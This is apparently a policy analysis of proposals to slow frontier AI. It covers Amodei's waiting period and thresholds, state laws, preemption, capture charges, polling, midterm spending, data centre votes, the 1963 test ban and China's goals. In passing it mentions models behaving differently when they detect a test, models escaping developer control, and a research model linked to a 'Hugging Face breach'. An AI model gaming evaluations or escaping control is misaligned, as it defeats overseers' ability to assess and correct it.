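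The law would therefore limit how often AI could build on its own improvements. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow about six rounds of improvement a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The law wouldn't limit how much better each new model was than the last, which is one reason Amodei also wants capability thresholds. The agency could extend the wait substantially if people needed longer to understand a new model.

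METR's findings give some support for targeting this loop. According to Freedom Bunker, METR estimated that AI doing AI research accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

Because the wait would apply only to "significantly more capable" models, a developer could train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and claim that none had to wait. Congress could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that completed a wait. The speed limit would also depend on evaluators having enough access to see which models were doing which research inside the company.

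### Compute caps or capability thresholds?

Amodei's fifth principle replaces the compute cap he had considered in September with capability thresholds. A cap is easier to check and doesn't depend on tests, but it treats careful and careless developers alike. It may also stop harmless work or miss a dangerous model trained with little compute. Capability thresholds depend on tests that catch dangerous abilities in time, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The better choice depends on whether evaluations improve faster than training methods, which nobody knows. A government could also use both, choosing which models to test by their compute and which to stop by their capabilities.

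Some people who don't run an AI company also support thresholds. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who write for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, propose them in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The thresholds would mark when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If research crossed one, the government would give companies incentives to move resources towards safety work or towards spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but they recommend preparing for it now because they think their version would otherwise be impossible to carry out.

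The thresholds would also depend more on the executive than the wait would. Congress could write a 60-day wait into the statute, and it would bind developers as soon as the law took effect. Thresholds would have no effect until an agency set them, and an administration opposed to slowing down could set them too high to matter.

### Which strategy would such a law serve?

Amodei's law would mainly support cooperative development, because American developers would keep building under shared rules and none could gain by ignoring them. It would also give the government legal power to stop a training run, which is the domestic part of the off switch that Barnett and Scher want. If the agency set its thresholds low enough, the law could amount to an American moratorium, but Congress can't impose one on China.

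That limit is the most common objection to the plan. Hot Air reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. This makes the size of America's lead less certain, though a single index doesn't prove that China has caught up. Amodei's answer is to slow China by other means, including three semiconductor bills that thezvi lists: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

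### What the states require

State governments have already passed frontier AI laws, but these mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators turned from liability to transparency after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 would have put duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, whereas California's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers.

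| Law or bill | What it requires | Whom it covers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety policies, risk disclosures, whistleblower protection, and incident reports usually within 15 days | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety policies, and incident reports within 72 hours | Large frontier developers, also with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
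| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure of safety procedures and tests, and incident reports | Frontier developers | Passed in 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Optional certification by private bodies that the state approves, in return for some protection in lawsuits | Developers that volunteer | Introduced in 2025 |
| California AB 1405 | Registration and conduct rules for AI auditors | Auditors | Introduced in 2025 |

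The start date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two California bills at the bottom of the table concern who checks developers, and the table describes them as their sponsors first proposed them. SB 813 resembles Amodei's plan for licensed private evaluators but differs on liability. According to thezvi, Amodei says that complying with AI regulation shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

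A state law can change what frontier developers do nationwide because they usually sell the same model everywhere. Making a separate version for California would be expensive, and once a company publishes a safety policy, people in every state can read it. Carmakers have long faced a similar choice over California's emissions rules. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, even though nearly all the affected farms are in other states.

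A large state could therefore try to enact Amodei's waiting period on its own. Parekh notes that Amodei also intends his principles for states and foreign governments. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting are "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. But a state would find it harder than the federal government to hire enough expert testers or use classified intelligence, and developers would probably sue.

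### The fight over preemption

In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax bill. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reported that Amodei objected in the *New York Times* that the ban would stop states from acting while there was no national policy to fall back on. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal state laws, and the states kept legislating.

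The dispute is now over what Congress should offer in exchange for preemption. A federal law can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that most Democrats resist weakening state safeguards, while technology groups complain about the cost of complying with different rules. Democratic control of Congress makes a broad ceiling less likely. But any bill still needs Trump's signature or a veto-proof majority, and Republicans may demand some preemption in exchange for their votes.

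Anthropic has taken more than one position. In June it wrote that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". The draft bill it was circulating in October would override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today. On 30 November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The October draft is compatible with the June statement but hard to reconcile with the November one, because disclosure and audits are central to Amodei's principles.

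### Are developers writing rules to exclude rivals?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, traces the theory of regulatory capture to the economist George Stigler, who showed how small, organised groups win favourable rules by lobbying legislators. Bruce Yandle added that such groups often ally with people who want the same rule on principle. In his example, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal drink. R Street says these alliances needn't be cynical.

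The case against Anthropic starts with costs. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that an audit costs a large company and a startup about the same, so it hurts the startup more, whereas liability grows with what a product does. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar point about Facebook in 2018, saying that larger companies have the resources to follow new rules and smaller ones may struggle. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) quotes him in an attack on AI companies' requests for regulation.

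Anthropic's draft bill shows what the company asked for, which makes it better evidence than the company's motives. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Politico revealed the draft on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

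The draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department or official could suspend it. That clause would also protect Anthropic from bans like the one imposed on two of its models in June without a judge's order.

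Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticizes the draft bill because it wouldn't let the government act against a model likely to kill only a few people, or one used for fraud. The article also reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said the draft was "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. So the draft is better evidence for the charge that Anthropic wants to limit the government's power over itself than for the charge that it wants to crush its rivals.

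The critics have a better argument about the threshold for coverage. Hot Air reports that Anthropic's sample legislation counts any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier, while today's leading models use about 10²⁷. Quartz (2026) reports the same threshold in the company's June framework. Hot Air is right that this is low. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which many startups could raise. By the same calculation, reaching California's threshold would cost about $140 million.

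A revenue test would exempt nearly every small developer if a federal law covered only companies that met both tests. Fernandez told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching $500 million in annual revenue, although WIRED thought a handful of promising ones might. The critics would have a strong case if meeting either test were enough for a company to be covered.

Townhall names Meta as the competitor most at risk, but it also says Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year. Meta can therefore easily afford audits, which weakens Townhall's argument. A better reason for concern is that Meta publishes the weights of some models. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded, so a regulator might reasonably be stricter with Meta. That would help Anthropic commercially even if the safety argument were correct.

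In August David Sacks again accused Amodei of regulatory capture (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Amodei replied on X that equating regulation with capture and concentrated power is an oversimplification, and that many people see regulation as a limit on corporate power. In November he wrote that the rules Anthropic supports apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies. Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, accepts that safety rules can protect established firms, but asks whether a developer alone should decide whether to release a dangerous model. That concern is a good reason to have a regulator, but not a good reason to accept rules drafted by a developer.

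*AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* (Goble, 2026) suggests asking who could afford to comply with a rule and who couldn't. By that test, Anthropic's record is mixed. Anthropic praised SB 53 for exempting smaller companies, but also said the law would formalise practices that it and other large developers already followed, so supporting it required little of them. In 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticised an early version of RAISE as a risk to smaller companies, although the bill's sponsor replied that it covered only companies spending over $100 million on computing for their final training runs. Amodei now lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass.

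Support for a rule that would hurt the company is better evidence of sincerity. Townhall complained in September that Amodei had said nothing about product liability, which it thought would cost Anthropic more than audits. By November he was defending existing liability law, though in his version a victim would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. The 60 to 90 day wait would most disadvantage whichever company had the best model for AI research. If Anthropic had that model and still lobbied for the wait, the capture theory would be hard to square with its behavior. If its lobbyists ask the new Congress for the low threshold and broad preemption in the October draft, Amodei's November essay will be much weaker evidence of what the company wants.

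## How can the public affect the choice?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but very few chose a candidate for Congress because of AI in the November 2026 midterms. Voters influenced AI development mainly through local votes on data centres, and their reasons usually had little to do with whether AI is safe.

### What people say they want

In a September poll by AP-NORC, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a YouGov poll of Americans for CBS News the same month, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and more wanted to slow it down (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Two polls from 2025 asked more directly about a ban, and both were sponsored by organisations that campaign for one: ControlAI in Britain and the Future of Life Institute in the United States.

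| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 US adults | Whether to stop AI or slow it down | Very few would stop it; more would slow it down |
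| YouGov for ControlAI | January 2025; 2,344 British adults | A law making developers prove that a system is safe before release | 87% in favour |
| Same British poll | Same | Outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until someone proves it safe and controllable |

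Public support depends heavily on how the question is worded. In Britain, it fell by 27 points when the question moved from proof of safety to a ban. The American figure of 64 per cent combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it is proven safe, so it doesn't show how many want a permanent ban. The AP-NORC figure is also 64 per cent, but it doesn't measure support for any policy, because someone can think AI is developing too fast and still oppose a law to slow it.

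Even a small change in how a poll question is framed can shift the result by several percentage points. In 2023 YouGov tried several versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and between 58 and 61 per cent of Americans supported the pause. The research group Rethink Priorities used wording it considered more neutral and found 51 per cent support.

Mentioning China makes an even bigger difference. Most people in the CBS News poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. But when AP-NORC asked how important various goals were, slightly under half rated competing with China as very or extremely important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten gave that rating to keeping AI under human control. Many Americans apparently want to develop AI more slowly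 and still stay ahead of China, which is possible only if the United States has a large enough lead or China slows down too.

Americans are also unusually worried about AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. A policy that is popular in the United States may therefore have much less support in South Korea, which makes essential parts for AI chips.

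### From opinion to votes

For public opinion to change policy, people have to care about the issue enough to act on it, which political scientists call salience. Someone has to organise them around a demand, and politicians have to believe they will lose their seats if they ignore it. A legislature or an official then has to turn the demand into a rule.

Few voters in the midterms treated AI as a whole as a top issue. Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said AI came last on his list of what drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites similar results from other pollsters. Under 1 per cent of voters in a *New York Times*/Siena poll in October called AI and data centres their most important issue, and Gallup found the subject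 ranked tenth out of 11, ahead of only climate change.

Exit polls seem to contradict this. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin cite an NBC News poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. The results probably differ because the polls asked different questions. A voter asked to pick one issue picks the cost of living, but the same voter can call a dozen issues major when asked about each in turn. The exit poll shows that data centres mattered to many people, but not that they changed many votes.

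Some evidence links opposition to data centres with the Democrats' victory. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among those who opposed a data centre in their community, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opponents still leaned Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey can't establish which came first, because people who had already turned against Trump may then have turned against data centres too. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed having a new data centre nearby, and that these opponents still voted predominantly Republican.

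Politicians did behave as if they felt threatened. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, pointed out that Republican Governor Greg Abbott of Texas and Democratic Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Shapiro won and Abbott lost, so changing position didn't decide either race by itself.

Voters who care about AI also have trouble knowing which party to reward. Labow reports that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. A party that expects no credit for an AI law has less reason to fight for one. That could change if Democrats use their new majorities to make AI their issue, as some have promised. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey as saying that technology executives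 would face so many subpoenas that they would need to plant forests to supply the paper.

### What did the AI industry's money buy?

People who run AI companies helped fund both sides of a fight over AI regulation in the midterms, which was waged by two networks of super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

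NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares their results:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

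The win rates (59 and 85 per cent) are weak evidence of either network's influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Most of the candidates the groups backed would probably have won anyway.

The Bores race is the most informative, since both sides treated it as a test. Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice the $8 million Leading the Future spent against him, and he lost. Leading the Future can claim a victory, but it can't show that its spending caused his defeat, because several other candidates were running, and Public First has even less evidence that its own spending worked.

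The victory may have hurt Leading the Future. Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. The network also spent over $4.1 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points. It spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.

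Public First has better evidence that it has allies in the new Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with its support. It is unclear whether its spending got them elected, since Democrats did well nearly everywhere. But both know how to write an AI law, which can be useful even if voters didn't elect them because of AI.

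Leading the Future has the easier task, though, because it wants no law and so needs to persuade only a minority of senators. Supporters of a law have to overcome both the filibuster and Trump's veto.

### How local opposition restricts compute

A town can stop a data centre. On 3 November voters decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided with limiting development in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The approved measures included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. The New Republic wrongly claimed in the headline of *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) that all ten states voted to ban data centres. No state held a statewide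 vote on a ban, and most of the local measures weren't bans.

People gave mostly local reasons for opposing data centres. In the August survey of 1,000 adults, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of electricity and water, while 13 per cent broadly distrusted AI or its industry. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes residents who were already struggling with their bills and feared what they would have to give up next. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School thinks wider anxiety about AI affects how people see data centres, which is plausible. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance.

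Such complaints can lead to statewide restrictions, as they did in Texas. In 2025 Abbott predicted that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in August 2026 it paused approvals for new data centres seeking power from its grid. Abbott didn't need Washington's agreement because the state runs most of its own grid and federal regulators have little say over it. The state's automatic permit system kept issuing some permits until the advocacy group Public Citizen noticed, and the state then shut the system down. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott, called it a pause "in name only" and has promised a moratorium on construction.

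The people in this dispute could limit AI development without deciding whether AI is dangerous. A developer refused electricity can't run more chips, whether officials were worried about household bills or superintelligence. Several Ohio measures set their limit at 25 megawatts. An Nvidia H100 with its servers and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so a site of that size could run about 18,000. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would need more than four years to perform the 10²⁷ operations used to train a leading model. Newer chips do more with each watt, but the towns that chose this limit have in effect barred frontier training at any single site, probably without intending to.

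The restrictions slow the industry less than they appear to. They mostly leave existing projects alone because state law often protects approvals that a developer already holds, as the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains. Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, and WVXU expects those with permits to go ahead largely as planned. The restrictions may also make existing data centres more valuable by limiting new competition, which would help developers that secured capacity early and hurt those still looking for it.

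Developers can also build elsewhere. The Cato Institute lists Google's announced $15 billion expansion in Malaysia among the consequences of the backlash, but doesn't show that the votes caused Google's decision. Training suits distant sites because it doesn't require quick responses to customers. After the midterms, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas. If he does, local bans would cost developers more.

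If a town objects to a data centre only because of its power use, water use and noise, the developer could pay for its own power plant, use less water and make less noise. The town would then have no reason to refuse, and the amount of AI training would be the same. A statewide ban on data centres would be harder to get around, and the group Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures to put one in Ohio's constitution.

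### Letters, protests, unions, churches and lawsuits

The open letter of March 2023 asked developers to pause, and none did. A second, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement showed that the demand had supporters in both parties, but signing it didn't commit anyone to vote, strike or spend money. A year later Sanders and Casar had a bill that went further, for a permanent ban, but nobody has shown that the statement led to it. The employees' letter of July 2026 asked for much less. It had about a hundredth as many signatures, and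 two leading developers endorsed it immediately.

Protest groups such as PauseAI have organised demonstrations, usually small, in several countries. In September 2025 activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither company stopped training. Protesters can draw attention to an issue, but these groups do not yet have a way to impose serious consequences on those who ignore them.

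Unions have leverage because they can withhold work. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from making writers use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. American dockworkers later won limits on automation at ports. These contracts govern how employers use a technology, but a screenwriters' union doesn't negotiate with the people who train the models. Unions could have more effect through elections. Mamo, who advised campaigns in Michigan, heard younger union members there worry about the careers they were just starting.

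Churches can reach some people whom other campaigners can't. Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI in a message for January 2024, and Pope Leo XIV has said that AI was one reason he took the name of Leo XIII, who wrote about industrial workers. The Vatican can raise the subject with Catholics in many countries at once, including conservatives who would distrust a campaign from Silicon Valley, but it has no vote or AI chips to bargain with.

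Lawsuits can force a company to pay or change a product. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, about 2 per cent of what it later raised in its IPO. But American federal courts generally require an injury that has happened or is about to happen, so a citizen who fears a future catastrophe will struggle to get a hearing. Members of the public can also sue over efforts to slow development. In September, four developers were sued on behalf of subscribers over an alleged agreement to slow down.

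### How public alarm helped to end atmospheric nuclear tests

The best precedent for public pressure leading to an arms treaty is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Public alarm began in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far more powerful than expected. Its fallout sickened the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Within about a year, some 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

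Scientists then gave people elsewhere a personal reason to fear nuclear tests. The tests released strontium-90, a radioactive substance that passes through grass and milk into children's bones. Researchers in St Louis asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth and found that strontium-90 levels were rising. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists. On 1 November 1961 about 50,000 American women left their homes and jobs to demonstrate against the tests.

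That pressure helped persuade the three powers to negotiate and produced a voluntary halt to testing in 1958, but it couldn't make the halt last. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed. The negotiators argued about verification for two more years. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check for underground tests, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept only two or three. The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, since each side could already detect the other kinds from a distance.

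The leaders also had to want a deal. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both, and both hoped to make it harder for other countries to get the bomb. To win over the Senate, President Kennedy promised the military a vigorous programme of underground testing, and a committee of citizens campaigned for the treaty over the summer. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, when polls showed public support of around 80 per cent.

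The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty addressed the fallout that had alarmed people, but not the arms race. Fallout and protests both declined, while the United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Campaigners on AI face the same danger if the public is alarmed about electricity bills or chatbots, because a government can fix those problems without slowing the development of more capable models.

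AI also has no equivalent yet of the strontium-90 that nuclear tests left in children's teeth. Fallout crossed borders, anyone with a laboratory could measure it, and stopping the tests stopped it. The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody, and outsiders know about it mostly from investigations that OpenAI agreed to. States also cannot detect each other's training runs as reliably as they could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere.

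### Restraint at home, and citizens in China

Voters can demand restraint at home more easily than a treaty, because they can punish their own governor for a data centre but have no vote on what a foreign government builds. Polls on China suggest that many Americans would stop supporting restraint if the US seemed to be losing to China as a result. A president who negotiated a joint slowdown could offer them restraint without falling behind. However, a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, and the midterms gave little sign that voters would reward a senator for supporting one. American public opinion fits pacing, which includes a hedge against China, better than a global moratorium.

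Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out, and they seem less inclined to complain about AI. In Ipsos polling summarised in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the population, and respondents may have been careful about what they told a pollster, though caution probably doesn't explain the whole 44-point gap.

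Public anger has still changed policy in China. In 2007 residents of Xiamen marched against a planned chemical plant, and the authorities moved it elsewhere. In November 2022 people in several cities protested against COVID restrictions. The government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks, though their economic cost and the spread of the virus were also forcing it to act. In both cases the harm was immediate and people could see who was responsible.

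The hardest step for Chinese citizens is organising. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people together to act. A Chinese equivalent of PauseAI could therefore expect trouble even if officials shared its worries. Scientists may have a better chance because they can speak to leaders privately. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped build his country's hydrogen bomb, urged officials to accept a nuclear test ban that exempted underground tests. Khrushchev accepted such a ban the following year.

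## What does China want, and what will it agree to?

China has agreed to talk with the United States about the risks of AI and to set up a channel for warnings about serious incidents. Neither government has agreed to slow AI development. Chinese citizens have little say, so a stricter agreement would depend on what the Communist Party's leaders want from AI and how well they control the companies that build it.

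### What the leadership wants

Official Chinese plans treat AI mainly as a source of economic growth. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a guideline called "AI+" for spreading AI through industry, science, public services and other areas. *Conflicting views* (Khodachek and Leksyutina, 2026) lists its targets: about 70 per cent penetration of AI devices and agents in key areas by 2027, more than 90 per cent by 2030, and an "intelligent economy" by 2035. These targets are official, but Khodachek and Leksyutina's praise for Beijing's motives deserves some scepticism, because they are Russian academics writing for a think tank backed by the state newspaper China Daily.

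The targets measure how widely people use AI, not how capable it is, so a factory running last year's model counts as much as one running the newest. A limit on the capability of new models would therefore do little damage to the plan, but a cap on all compute could do a lot, because serving hundreds of millions of users also takes chips. This suggests that Beijing would accept capability thresholds more readily than compute caps, although Chinese officials have not taken that position and it is only an inference from the plan.

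The Party also wants to stay in control. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to ensure that its output upholds "core socialist values", and they must pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion. President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. In November 2026 he told Trump that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Party doesn't tolerate an independent press, so it has good reason to fear AI it can't control. But so far China's rules have done much more to restrict AI output than to stop a powerful system from escaping its developer's control.

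China's leadership has security reasons to want both more AI and safer AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

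Beijing also wants to be free of American chip restrictions. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reported that on 13 November foreign minister Wang Yi asked American visitors for more cooperation on AI and objected to treating technology as a security matter. China can apply pressure of its own because it dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that many electronic and military products require. The Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Beijing*, written after a visit in late 2025, concluded that Chinese leaders believed this one source of pressure had put them on equal terms with Washington. They would be unlikely to accept a slowdown just because America demanded it.

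China also wants a larger part in writing international rules. It announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and followed it with an action plan in 2025, both centred on the United Nations and on helping developing countries adopt AI. In November 2025 Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization that could set rules and make AI a public good, and officials have suggested Shanghai as its seat, according to Liberal.gr's *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»*. Developing countries have reason to like the proposal, since it offers them technology as well as a vote. It is a weak plan for restraint, because an organisation that exists to spread AI has no obvious reason to stop anyone from building more powerful AI.

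### How much control does Beijing have over its developers?

The Chinese government can stop a company faster than the US government can. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the flotation of the payments company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history at the time, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators in public. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and a seat on the subsidiary's board. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's blacklisting in two courts, but a Chinese developer has no realistic way to challenge a similar decision.

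Officials can use that power only against dangers they know about. The 2023 rules exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the Chinese public, so they would not cover a research model running inside a laboratory, like the one behind the Hugging Face breach.

The companies have their own goals. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate aim was artificial superintelligence. Alibaba had already planned to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years. Two smaller developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now have public shareholders who expect growth. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which wins them users abroad but means Beijing cannot recall those models.

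The state and Chinese companies disagree most clearly over chips. Officials want developers to buy Chinese chips, while developers want the fastest ones available. In 2025 regulators reportedly told large companies to stop ordering certain Nvidia products. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it may buy. But Chinese companies had been renting access to better ones in data centres abroad. On 16 November, new American rules closed a loophole that had given China access to billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips, according to experts cited in WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). So even in China developers find ways around policies that slow them down, and Beijing would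 have to watch them closely to keep any promise of restraint.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Some specialists think Beijing is trying to build superintelligence first, while others think it mainly wants to put existing AI to use everywhere. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, treated the competition as a race. It recommended an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Critics said the commission gave little evidence of a similar Chinese project. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the American government's overseas broadcaster.

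The case that China is focused on adopting AI rests on what it has done. The Atlantic Council's visitors toured an automated factory and rode in robotaxis around Beijing, and came away thinking that American companies worry about who will reach AGI first while China concentrates on deployment. That is an impression from a one-week organised trip, but the AI+ targets also suggest that deployment is the priority. A government in an all-out race would probably gather its scarce chips into one or two secret projects and stop its companies from giving away their best models, and China appears to have done neither.

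Official language doesn't settle what China wants. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI. The phrase is consistent with both a race to build AGI and a more modest aim such as better factory software.

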